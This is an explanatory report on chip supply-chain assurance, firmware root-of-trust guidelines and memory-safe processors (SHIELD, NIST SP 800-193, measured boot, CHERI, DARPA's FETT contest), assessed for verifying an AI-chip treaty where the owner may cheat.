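Taking chips apart is too slow for ordinary supply chains. When DARPA (2014) launched the Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) program, it cited more than one million suspect parts in two years. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation.

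SHIELD put a second chip, called a dielet, into the package of the chip it was meant to protect. The dielet was to be 0.1 millimeters on each side. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) listed targets of up to 100,000 transistors, less than 50 microwatts of power and a price of a fraction of a cent. By 2019, the target price was one cent, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019).

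SRI built a dielet of the planned size, only 0.03 millimeters thick, using a 28-nanometer process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, explain that it has no battery and carries both of its antennas on the chip, which makes it easy to embed. A check works like this:

1. During testing at the factory, the manufacturer stores a 64-bit identity number and a secret 256-bit key in the dielet, and enrolls both with a server.
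2. Someone places the dielet in a chip's package, and the server records which part it belongs to.
3. An inspector later holds a reader, controlled by a phone or tablet, close to the package. The reader's radio waves power the dielet.
4. The server sends a challenge through the reader. The dielet uses its key to compute a response, and the server checks it.

Bernstein and colleagues report that the whole exchange took one to two seconds, including internet delay. SRI demonstrated it with a dielet inside the package of a commercial FPGA.

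The design also included sensors that work without power. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* page says they were meant to record attempts to take images of the chip, unsolder it or remove its lid. The dielet was deliberately fragile so that a counterfeiter could not move it intact to another package.

Leef, who also managed SHIELD, said in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that the technology had reached technology readiness level 6, which normally means a prototype has been demonstrated in realistic conditions. He put the cost below one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. DARPA was looking for companies to adopt the technology and planned to build on it in AISS. SHIELD has since ended, and no announcement of mass production seems to have followed.

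SHIELD was well suited to preventing counterfeiting for profit, because nobody would spend thousands of dollars to fake a cheap part. A state that wants to hide an accelerator has a much larger budget. The check also authenticates only the dielet, so a corrupt packaging plant could put a genuine dielet next to an altered chip.

Rival states would also have a problem with SHIELD's use of AES, in which both sides share the same secret key. Whoever controls the server that stores the keys could imitate every dielet, and SRI kept them on Amazon's cloud service. Instead of shared keys, a treaty would need public-key signatures, like those used in remote attestation.

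### Dividing production between two factories

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tried to prevent tampering by hiding part of the design from the factory. Polla (2011) explains the method, called split manufacturing, in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*. An advanced commercial factory, possibly abroad, makes the transistors. A secure American plant then adds the metal wiring that connects them. Without the wiring, the first factory should find it hard to tell what the circuit does or where a Trojan would be useful.

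The planners had to decide where to divide the work between the advanced factory and the secure plant. The lowest wires are packed as closely as the transistors, so a secure plant that adds all the wiring needs almost the same precision as the advanced factory. If the advanced factory adds the first layer or two of wiring, the secure plant can use older equipment, but the advanced factory learns more about the circuit.

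IARPA planned a four-year program whose goals for bidders were to start at 130 nanometers and reach 22 nanometers, with nearly 100% assurance against malicious circuits. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, concludes that the idea would not be practical in the near future. Each pair of factories effectively creates a new manufacturing process, which is expensive to develop, and the two companies would have to share closely guarded information. The economics look even worse for AI accelerators because so few leading factories could be paired.

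IARPA also worked on inspection through its Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN) program, which sought faster ways to image advanced chips. X-rays are attractive for this because they could leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues say that X-ray and infrared methods either need a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator) or have limited resolution. Inspectors could not bring a synchrotron to a data center, so they would have to send a few sample chips out to use one.

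### The Trusted Foundry program

Since 2004, the Pentagon has relied mainly on vetting factories. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits manufacturers under the Trusted Foundry program, which controls who can see a design and handle it during production. Defense Department rules require accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for important military systems. According to the National Academies, one workshop participant objected that the rules cover only custom chips, while off-the-shelf parts make up most of the electronics in critical systems. The rules would not cover a standard commercial accelerator.

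Accreditation also limits the Pentagon's choice of technology. For ten years, IBM was the only accredited source of standard digital chips more advanced than 90 nanometers. It then sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries, and the Pentagon had to negotiate to keep its access. NDIA reported in 2017 that the program's most advanced node was 32 nanometers. Commercial factories were already producing chips at 14 and 16 nanometers by then. Semiconductor Digest reports that DMEA later accredited GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, which gave the Pentagon its most advanced trusted source of custom chips.

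The Pentagon has therefore explored "quantifiable assurance": collecting measurable evidence that a chip from a commercial plant is safe, instead of requiring the plant to have classified facilities or staff with security clearances. NDIA's working group had suggested a similar approach, with three levels of trust based on the threat and the harm a compromised chip could do.

One source of evidence would be a comparison of chips against their designs, as TRUST attempted. NDIA estimated in 2017 that checking one sampled chip this way would cost $100,000 to $500,000, and suggested doing so for each production lot. If a lot contained 1,500 accelerators, the higher figure would add about $330 to the cost of each, a small fraction of its price. But a leading accelerator would probably cost far more to examine than the chips NDIA had in mind, and finding that one chip matches its design does not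 prove that the rest of the lot does.

The change has been slow. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, from a 2023 panel, quotes the Defense Department's position that it could not plan a transition until the new method had proved at least as protective as Trusted Foundry. That is hard to prove because nobody seems to have measured how much protection accreditation provides. Rambus, a chip-security company, says recent National Security Agency guidance still directs military programs to accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver.

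An American security clearance would mean little to a Chinese inspector. Measurements of the chip itself would be more useful under a treaty, because the other side could repeat them.

### NIST and the records that follow a chip

NIST has mostly worked on records. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built a prototype for checking whole computers, described in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Special Publication 1800-34, 2022). The manufacturer signs a list of the computer's components and ties it to a security chip inside the machine. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software compares the list with the components it finds, and can repeat the check during use.

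This procedure would detect a swapped component, including an accelerator if the list covered it and the accelerator could identify itself reliably. It would miss a Trojan inside a component that reported the right identity. The prototype showed that commercial products could work together in this way, but it did not measure how often they catch a skilled attacker.

NIST then asked the chip industry what records it needed. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2024 meeting of 98 people from government, companies, universities and standards bodies. An Intel engineer told them that the industry had no standard way even to describe the phases of a chip's supply chain. Teams within Intel had modeled threats so differently that they struggled to exchange information.

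At a second workshop in April 2025, companies chose traceability, the ability to follow a chip from one owner to the next, as their top goal. A third, in January 2026, brought in large buyers such as Google, Microsoft and Volkswagen. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that participants agreed no company could solve the problem alone, but did not agree on who should pay. They were willing to adopt common terms and ways of exchanging data, but few wanted to replace their own systems or reveal business secrets.

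The companies and NIST had fairly modest plans. A group of cloud and chip companies wanted to agree within about six months on the minimum data that should accompany a chip, then try it out and estimate the cost. NIST planned to start a prototype in 2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. Some companies have applied for CHIPS Act money for this work.

Arms-control inspectors could use a common record format, so negotiators would not have to invent one. But a car-industry group asked how to verify data from foreign sources, a question that matters even more under a treaty. The effort also lacks some important companies. Lightman and colleagues list AMD and Intel among the speakers and panelists in January 2026, but not Nvidia or TSMC.

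### A register of accelerators

These methods would be most useful for keeping a register of declared chips. Suppose a state declares 100,000 accelerators and 1% of the entries are false. An inspector who picks 300 entries at random and checks the chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The inspector has to test each device at close range, or the operator could relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. SHIELD's short-range reader is a good model for this test.

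A register gives no direct information about chips that the state left out. If manufacturers shared complete production records, an inspector could list the accelerators that had left a factory but never appeared in any register. The list would not show where those chips were, and it would omit chips made in a secret factory. A register also would not show what the genuine chips had computed.

Checking an accelerator's circuits would be much harder than checking its identity. The German-led group needed 36 hours to image about one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. At that speed, one microscope would need 3.4 years for a chip of 800 mm², and accelerators have finer features. Better microscopes, and more of them, could shorten this considerably. But manufacturers often combine several chips in one package, often with stacks of memory, and an inspector would have to separate and examine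 each piece.

Published research on reverse engineering lags well behind current chip manufacturing. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering of chips and circuit designs. Most of the work on manufactured chips that disclosed a process node covered 180 to 28 nanometers, and only four papers covered 22 nanometers or below. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that chips made at current nodes cannot be properly verified. That may be too pessimistic about well-funded laboratories. The head of one American company told NDIA's working group in 2017 that engineers could reconstruct a 14-nanometer design from one to five samples. However, two rival states would need a method that both could repeat, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results from only seven of the papers.

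This strengthens the case for a separate guarantee processor, preferably one made with older technology. On the 65-nanometer chip, Puschner and colleagues found every change, with six false alarms, in about 26 hours of imaging and computation. A chip of that generation could store keys and sign reports, but it would probably be too slow to recompute samples of a modern accelerator's work, so that part of the design would need a newer process and would be harder to inspect.

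## What do NIST's firmware and root-of-trust guidelines require?

A chip that passes every check of its origin can still send false reports if someone has altered its firmware. Since 2011, NIST has published guidelines for manufacturers on preventing such changes, detecting them and recovering from them. It wrote the guidelines for federal agencies, and other organizations can follow them voluntarily. They do not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. Their many "shall" statements therefore bind only manufacturers that want to claim that their products conform.

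### From the BIOS to the whole machine

NIST began with the BIOS, the first software a computer's main processor runs at startup. The BIOS tests the hardware and loads the operating system, so malware hidden there starts before most security software. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-147; Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011) asked for signed updates, write protection for the stored BIOS and safeguards against bypassing these controls. It also allowed manufacturers to support updates installed in person at the machine. The guidelines covered desktops and laptops, and excluded supply-chain tampering and physical replacement of the BIOS chip. NIST's draft for servers excluded the same two attacks, according to Route Fifty's *BIOS' 'privileged position' makes it a target for sophisticated attacks* (2012).

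A companion draft, SP 800-155, covered measurement, which here means computing a hash of the firmware to identify the version a machine is running. *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011), as the draft was titled, described how computers could report these hashes to a central server. NIST never finalized the draft. Dick Wilkins of the firmware company Phoenix Technologies said in a talk, *Firmware Integrity Measurements and Attestation*, that the industry had not widely accepted or implemented it. NIST gave the technical material to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, and retired the draft in October 2024.

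In May 2018 NIST extended its advice to the rest of the machine with SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). A computer may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, and Regenscheid's 2017 draft lists network cards, disks, power supplies and even some fans among the parts that have them. The draft also lists GPUs. It describes them mainly as devices for displaying output to a user, but warns that an attacker could use a GPU as a base for attacking the rest of the system.

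NIST does not seem to have revised SP 800-193 since publishing it, and its March 2026 list of drafts contains no new version. Some of the details are becoming outdated. The 2017 draft requires signatures with at least 112 bits of strength, meaning that forging one should take at least about 2¹¹² operations. A large quantum computer could break the signature types that NIST approved at the time, and in 2024 NIST published a draft plan for replacing them. An accelerator whose keys and signature-checking code are permanently fixed could not switch to the replacements.

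### Protection, detection and recovery

SP 800-193 has three principles: protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect changes that get through, and recover a working version. The 2017 draft gives each function its own root of trust.

To protect firmware, the root of trust for update holds a public key and signature-checking code, and it must verify a new firmware image before the update is complete. The device must also block other ways of writing to its firmware storage and prevent unauthorized rollbacks to older versions with known weaknesses. Software on the main processor must not be able to interfere with the most important firmware while that firmware is running. Similar rules cover settings that affect security, and an administrator must authorize changes to those settings.

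The draft distinguishes authentic updates from authorized ones. An update is authentic if it comes unaltered from a recognized source, usually the manufacturer. It is authorized if someone with authority over the machine, typically granted by its owner, has agreed to install it.

To detect corruption, another root of trust checks the firmware before the device runs it, normally by verifying a signature or comparing hashes. Corrupting the firmware must not automatically give an attacker control of the checker. When the checker finds corruption, it must be able to start a recovery. The draft recommends but does not require that it also be able to log the event and notify someone.

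The root of trust for recovery then restores an authentic copy from protected storage or over a network. Automatic recovery is fastest after an attack on many machines, but an administrator may prefer to investigate first because overwriting the firmware can destroy evidence. The draft recommends keeping the corrupted image where practical. It also warns against recovery policies that specify a particular version, since that may be the version the attacker just exploited.

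Some devices are too simple to do all this alone. The draft calls such a device a "symbiont" and lets it rely on a better-equipped "host" device in the same machine. For example, an accelerator card without its own root of trust could depend on the server's management controller. The host must itself meet the guidelines, and the two must communicate over a secure channel.

A machine counts as resilient only if every device it needs for full operation meets all the guidelines. For an AI server, those devices would presumably include the accelerators. But a machine can be resilient without proving anything to an outsider. Remote attestation, which provides such proof, comes from the line of work that began with SP 800-155.

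### One boot of a server with an accelerator

Suppose an operator writes accelerator firmware that leaves half of the chip's operations out of its counters. A measured boot, in which each stage records the next, could expose the change as follows:

1. The verifier collects reference values, the hashes of the approved firmware. Regenscheid and Scarfone call these "golden measurements" and expect the manufacturer to supply them for firmware. A matching hash shows that two copies are identical, so someone still has to examine the approved code to find out what it does.
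2. When the power comes on, the server runs a small piece of fixed code, which hashes the first changeable firmware before running it. This identifies that firmware, provided the fixed code is sound and nothing else can run first. The smaller and earlier the code is, the fewer opportunities an attacker has.
3. Each stage hashes the next one and then hands over control. A dishonest stage could lie about everything after it, but the stage before it has already recorded its hash. The record is therefore reliable up to and including the first dishonest stage.
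4. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a running summary of the measurements. Software can add to this summary but cannot overwrite it. The verifier has to assume that the TPM received its measurements from the server's real boot.
5. The accelerator measures its own firmware in a similar way. If its root of trust works, the operator's altered firmware produces an unfamiliar hash.
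6. The TPM and the accelerator each sign their measurements together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The signatures show that the reports are new and come from whoever holds the two keys. They don't show that the keys are still inside the chips, or that this accelerator is in this server.
7. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values. The altered firmware has no match, so the verifier rejects the report.

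The fourth step depends on a simple calculation. For each new measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the value *R* in its register with

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If three stages have measurements *a*, *b* and *c*, and the register starts at zero, it ends up with *H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*). Changing *b* changes the final value, and an attacker cannot feasibly find a later measurement that would change it back. The server keeps the full list of measurements in ordinary memory. The verifier can repeat the calculation from that list and see whether it produces the signed value.

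Measurement can catch a change that a signature check would miss. If the manufacturer had signed the altered firmware, perhaps on its government's orders, the accelerator would accept it as authentic, but the firmware's hash would still differ from the one the verifier had approved.

But a measurement describes the firmware only at the moment it was hashed. *Peacock* (2026), a proposed monitoring system, is designed to defend against attackers who change firmware after the signature checks or exploit it while it runs. It records what the firmware does during and after boot, protects the record cryptographically and lets a remote party check it. A treaty verifier would need similar monitoring on the accelerator.

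The list of approved firmware could also become long. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight per server, has 1,250 servers. If each server contained 50 devices with firmware, the verifier would have to account for 62,500 devices. Most would run one of a few dozen versions, but a technician who replaced a network card could introduce a new version and cause a false alarm.

### Locating a server in the cloud

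NIST has also built prototypes that use attestation to decide where a program may run. Some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders, which is difficult when a cloud service moves work between data centers. Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman (2016) give this as a reason for NIST's work on location. NIST described one of the prototypes in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015), Internal Report (IR) 7904, which had co-authors from Intel and the cloud-security company HyTrust.

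Route Fifty (2013) described an early version in which the server used a feature of Intel processors to measure its software as it started, and stored the results in the TPM. The server then sent a signed report to a "trust authority", a separate system that judged whether the server was in an approved state.

An administrator stored a tag representing the server's location in its TPM. The signed report included a hash of the tag, and the management software could restrict a customer's work to servers with the right tag.

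The prototype reported the location an administrator had written in the server's tag and did not measure it, so a server moved to another country with its tag unchanged would still report the old location. Customers had to trust that administrator, the people who controlled the building, the makers of the processor and TPM, and whoever ran the trust authority. That may be reasonable for a company that has a contract with its cloud provider. But an inspector would have to see each server in person before using its tag, and would then need seals, cameras or repeat visits to find out whether it had moved. The newer location checks that interest export-control officials try to measure distance instead.

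NIST developed the approach further in its IR 8320 series on hardware-enabled security. The first report surveys methods for protecting cloud data centers. NIST describes IR 8320A as a prototype for protecting containers (applications packaged with the files they need) in a cloud shared by several customers. IR 8320B adds encryption of the packaged applications and rules about who can access data. IR 8320C covers the keys and certificates that machines use to identify themselves, and IR 8320D uses confidential computing to protect them. NIST's March 2026 list still includes the last two as drafts, but it also includes some reports that NIST has since finished.

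IR 8320B is probably the most relevant to a treaty. A key server can withhold the key to an encrypted application from any machine that fails attestation, so failure has an immediate consequence. A treaty body could use the same method to withhold permission from an accelerator running unapproved firmware. But this would work only if the accelerator could not run without permission. Similarly, an owner who already had an unencrypted copy of the application would not need the key.

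### Using components to watch each other

NIST's most recent idea is to use the many small processors in a computer as monitors. In *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems* (CSWP 52), Venkataramani and Rekhi (2026) propose changing the firmware of existing components so that they passively observe traffic on the bus, the shared connection between parts of the machine. The components would exchange their observations and use a consensus algorithm to identify a component that an attacker had taken over.

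This could be cheap, since the components are already there. Observing traffic also comes closer to recording what a machine does than hashing its firmware at startup. But many consensus algorithms work only if less than a third of the participants are dishonest, so a network of seven monitors could tolerate two. An owner who could replace the firmware in all seven could make them agree on a false account. The method would be more convincing if different companies, or rival states, controlled the firmware of different monitors.

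Accelerators also exchange much of their data over dedicated links, which a monitor on the server's main bus would not capture. Venkataramani and Rekhi describe design mechanisms, and NIST calls their paper an "early step" toward further research. A version for verifying a treaty would need monitors on the accelerator links and a test against an operator trying to deceive them.

### From guidelines to products

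In his 2017 draft, Regenscheid thanks engineers from AMD, Cisco, Dell, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, so companies that would build products to the guidelines helped shape them. He also credits National Security Agency staff with "substantial contributions", which is unlikely to reassure a Chinese inspector. The earlier BIOS guidelines became an international standard, ISO/IEC 19678, in 2015, as Regenscheid explained in Firmware Security's *Interview with Andrew Regenscheid of NIST*. The measurement work carried over into the Trusted Computing Group's specifications. TianoCore's *Overview*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source firmware project, lists one that defines a format for reference values.

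Open-source projects have since begun to supply designs for the root of trust. Google and its partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as an open design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block that manufacturers can build into data-center processors and accelerators. It measures the chip's firmware and gives the chip an identity for attestation. Both projects help meet an inspector's need for a design that the other side can examine. However, a company that supports Caliptra may not have built it into its current accelerators.

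OpenPRoT, a third open-source project, deals with the root of trust for a whole machine. Its *Firmware Resiliency* adopts the three principles of SP 800-193, but the sections on how the root of trust and the connected devices would follow them contain only "TBD".

Nvidia says its H100 has a root of trust on the chip, checks its firmware at startup, and produces signed attestation reports that customers can compare with reference values Nvidia publishes. These features cover much of the boot sequence above, but one company makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values. They also don't establish that the H100 meets all of SP 800-193, which includes requirements for recovery. NIST does not appear to certify products against the guidelines, so a treaty would need its own tests.

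### When the owner is the suspect

NIST's guidelines help hardware owners keep attackers out. In treaty verification, the owner may be the attacker, and could cheat by using some of the powers that NIST gives to owners.

| Requirement or option | If the owner may cheat |
|---|---|
| Check firmware before it runs | Still useful, as long as the owner cannot change the checker |
| Accept only signed updates | Still useful if the owner does not control the signing key |
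| Block older versions with known flaws | Still useful if the verifier helps decide which versions to block |
| Let the owner authorize updates and settings | Fails unless the verifier can reject a change or at least see it |
| Let someone at the machine bypass signed updates | Fails, because the owner's staff are always at the machine |
| Log corruption and send alerts | Fails as written, because the functions are optional and serve the owner |
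| Restore firmware after an attack | Keeps machines working, but can erase evidence of cheating |

Some of NIST's ideas about attestation apply well to AI chips. Regenscheid and Scarfone say that the strongest measurement systems should resist forgery even by someone who knows everything that has ever been in software-readable memory. A chip's owner could easily obtain that knowledge, so a treaty should require this standard. It would not stop an owner from opening the chip to extract a key, because the guidelines do not cover physical attacks.

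Control of the signing key is harder to settle, because a government could order a manufacturer to sign altered firmware. Requiring signatures from several states, as in the flexHEG design, would reduce this risk. The key store would need the same protection, since anyone who could add a key could approve their own firmware. The verifier should also be aware that "immutable" in the 2017 draft means only that nobody can change the code through the normal methods available in the field. The manufacturer may still be able to change it with service tools connected directly to the machine.

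A treaty verifier would also have to assess the reports itself, using a separate system and its own reference values. In SP 800-155, an organization's own administrators run the system that requests and assesses reports, and they can record the approved settings when they first set up a machine. To produce reference values independently, the verifier's engineers would have to read the firmware's source code, build the approved version themselves and compute its hash. Accelerator makers generally keep that code secret, so the two sides might have to do this work in a jointly controlled facility.

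SP 800-155 also allows a certificate that shows only that a device belongs to a group. This protects privacy in some settings, but a verifier who received 1,000 reports with such certificates could not tell whether they came from 1,000 accelerators or one.

The option to update a machine in person would have to be removed. NIST included it so that an administrator could recover a device when signed updates no longer worked, and acknowledges in the draft that a rogue administrator could abuse it. Without it, an operator might have to send some broken accelerators back to the manufacturer or wait for an inspector before repairing them.

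## What did the American and British memory-safety chip programs show?

A treaty verifier could read a chip's firmware, approve it and confirm its hash, and still miss a mistake that lets an attacker take control while the firmware runs. Many such mistakes involve memory. Much of the world's firmware is written in C and C++. Programs in these languages find their data through pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory. An ordinary processor doesn't check whether a pointer leads to the data the programmer meant.

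The two classic memory-safety errors are the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, and use-after-free, in which it keeps using memory it has already given back. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) cites a Google estimate that about 75% of the vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks (which use flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) are related to memory safety.

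Programmers can avoid most of these errors by using a safer language such as Rust. As Android's developers adopted such languages, the share of its vulnerabilities that involved memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years. But rewriting old code is slow and expensive, so DARPA and the British government paid for processors that catch the errors.

### A buffer overflow on two chips

The best-known design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which came mainly from the University of Cambridge. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which holds an address, the range of memory the program may reach, and what the program may do there, such as read or write. On a 64-bit chip, a capability takes 128 bits plus a one-bit tag that marks it as valid. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and cannot give the new one wider limits. If ordinary data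 overwrites a capability, the hardware clears the tag.

Take firmware that copies a 16-byte label from each incoming request, written by a programmer who forgot to check the label's length. Right after the label, the chip stores the return address, where the processor will continue once the copying is done. An attacker sends a label of 24 bytes. On an ordinary chip, the attack works like this:

1. The first 16 bytes fill the space for the label.
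2. The next eight bytes overwrite the return address.
3. The processor finishes copying and jumps to the address the attacker supplied. In a guarantee processor, this could be the code that signs a report, so that the firmware skips the code that checks it.

On a CHERI chip, the capability for the label covers only 16 bytes. The processor checks each write against that limit and stops the program when it tries to write a seventeenth byte. If the attacker found another way to write over the return address, the hardware would clear the address's tag and the processor would not jump to it. The attacker could still crash the program and prevent a report, but a verifier would notice a missing report more easily than a false one.

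Use-after-free errors are harder to stop because the system has to cancel old capabilities before it reuses the memory. Stopping them depends partly on the allocator, the software that hands out memory and takes it back. Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023) attacked several allocators in *Picking a CHERI Allocator* and found that all but one were vulnerable to some of the attacks. The vulnerable ones included the default in CheriBSD, an operating system adapted for CHERI.

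CHERI also misses some errors, which are left to other tools. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that CHERI doesn't prevent a program from reading memory it has not yet written to, which may contain someone else's old data. CHERI also wouldn't catch a mistake in the program's logic, such as a wrong formula for counting operations.

### How Britain paid for Morello

DARPA has supported the Cambridge team since 2010, and the chip designer Arm has worked with it since 2014. But the technology stalled because chip companies would not build hardware that had no software, and software companies would not write for hardware that did not exist. The British government launched Digital Security by Design in 2019 to solve this problem, according to the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

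The program began with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. UKRI later added £13.5 million and now puts industry's contribution at £270 million. RSM had counted £238 million, but more than half of that was "aligned" investment, which companies such as Google and Microsoft made outside the funded projects. The industry figure is therefore better evidence of interest in the technology than of what companies spent on the program.

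The largest grant, £37.5 million, went to Arm to build a prototype called the Morello board with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh. Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), the Cambridge security group's blog, describes the board's processor as a high-end 7-nanometer design based on Arm's Neoverse N1, which major cloud providers use in their servers. Researchers could therefore test CHERI on a realistic server processor as well as in simulations.

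Nine academic projects and six industrial demonstrations received funding, in areas from online shopping to cars. Another 51 companies tried the technology through an access program, most of them on Morello. The program almost certainly missed its target of getting positive evaluations of the board from 200 companies. About 80% of survey respondents were positive, but RSM mentions only 14 respondents, six of them businesses.

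Researchers also tried to prove that the design was secure. According to Innovate UK Business Connect (2021), the Cambridge team wrote a formal model of the architecture (the rules for what each instruction does) and had a computer check proofs about it. One important property is that no sequence of instructions can give a program more access than it started with. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every sequence. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that Morello's architecture provides "strong encapsulation", which roughly means that code can keep its data private even when hostile code runs on the same processor.

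Proofs are attractive to rival states because each side can check them on its own computers. But these proofs cover the architecture, not the finished chip. A design mistake in the circuits, or a hardware Trojan inserted at the factory, could break the rules that the proofs assume.

### Speed and porting costs

Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, so a 64-byte block of cache, the processor's small fast memory, holds four capabilities instead of eight pointers. According to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), which reports measurements on Morello, this halves the effective cache for programs that use many pointers. Text, numbers and model weights stay the same size.

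CHERI's overall effect on program speed is harder to estimate. Bramley and colleagues compared allocators in CHERI and ordinary modes on Morello and concluded that the comparison was not meaningful. They did not fully understand why, but thought immature compilers and prototype hardware mattered at least as much as the capabilities. A commercial CHERI chip might lose much less speed than Morello, but these results don't show whether it would.

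Moving a single program to CHERI seems fairly easy, but updating all the software on a device would be a large job. UKRI's evaluation reports that the funded projects changed less than 0.1% of the code, which would be under 1,000 lines in a program of a million. The evaluation also concludes that the work needed to update the software for phones and similar devices would be "prohibitive" without demand from a major supplier. In 100 million lines of code, 0.1% is still 100,000 lines, and every company whose software runs on the device would have to recompile and test it. A guarantee processor would run a small amount of new firmware, so this problem would hardly arise.

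The evaluation gives two figures for the share of known memory-safety vulnerabilities that CHERI can mitigate, 70% in one place and 100% in another. The lower figure may have been confused with the share of all reported vulnerabilities that involve memory safety, which is also about 70%. Neither figure comes from products in use, because no CHERI products were on sale when RSM finished its work in July 2025.

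### From phones to microcontrollers

The government had expected Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design, which phone makers would then adopt. RSM thought this unlikely in the medium term. Besides the software problem, CHERI has to compete for space on the chip with features that customers are already asking for. Arm told the evaluators that it was still interested.

In 2022, Microsoft introduced CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in devices such as sensors and industrial machines. Digital Security by Design then paid the nonprofit lowRISC to develop test boards, one of which sells for about £340.

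RSM judged the program a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs. Its evidence came mostly from program documents and interviews, many with funding recipients. It had no comparison group, so it could not measure what would have happened without the public money. Still, the microcontroller work has since led to a chip. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced in March that SCI Semiconductor, a British startup, had received its first ICENI chips, which run at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of the company wrote the post.

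Later in the year, SCI's investor Mercia reported in *Start-up behind world’s first ‘memory-safe’ chip raises £5m* that SCI had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million. So commercial demand exists, but the British government is still paying for much of the work.

It is also trying to create more customers. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes four projects that were due to start in April 2026 and aim to reach technology readiness level 8, the second-highest, by March 2030. The two for defense and national security are a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations and a security module that protects navigation and timing equipment. The other two would control electricity demand and local power networks. In July 2026, UKRI invited bids for a £7.7 million center to help bring CHERI into commercial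 use (UKRI, 2026).

One government contract is closer to what a treaty would need. The chip company EnSilica received £5 million to develop a secure processor that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to Lindsay's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. A guarantee processor would need similar protection if its signatures had to remain trustworthy for decades.

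The shortage of chips remains a problem. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), an interim study for the industry group CHERI Alliance, puts it first among five obstacles and specifically mentions the lack of chips that can run Linux.

### DARPA's hacking contest

DARPA started a broader program, System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), in 2017. It wanted to fix the hardware weaknesses that malware exploits, so that companies would not have to keep patching their software (DARPA, 2020). In IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, program manager Keith Rebello listed seven classes of weakness: buffer errors, privilege escalation, resource management, information leakage, numeric errors, code injection and cryptographic attacks.

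From July to October 2020, DARPA let outsiders attack the designs in a contest called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). The SSITH teams had added their defenses to processors based on the open RISC-V standard and emulated them on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. They installed ordinary software, including applications with known flaws that an attacker could exploit on an unprotected chip. Participants could also write their own flawed applications and earned cash for successful attacks.

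According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 emulated processors. They found ten vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high severity. Most of the reports involved applications the participants had written themselves, which suggests the defenses worked well against the known flaws DARPA had supplied.

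Most of the critical vulnerabilities came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system. In one case, an attacker stole Linux's password authentication manager from a protected area by hacking the firmware that monitored security. A guarantee processor could fail in the same way, so its testers should attack the whole system, not just the processor design.

DARPA said the teams fixed four of the flaws during the contest, although its contest page lists three. In 2021 DARPA released the testing platform as open source so other groups could run similar contests. SSITH's final phase was supposed to produce a physical chip and adapt the defenses to Arm and x86 processors. Three teams had already moved their designs to Arm, but there seems to be no public record of a second contest on the finished chips.

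The contest proved that ten flaws existed. It could not show how many were left. The average participant spent only about 22 hours on the task, and the total effort was about six and a half years of work for one person. Suppose a flaw takes *T* hours of skilled work to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability that a contest of 13,000 hours misses it is then

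*P* = *e*^(−13,000/*T*).

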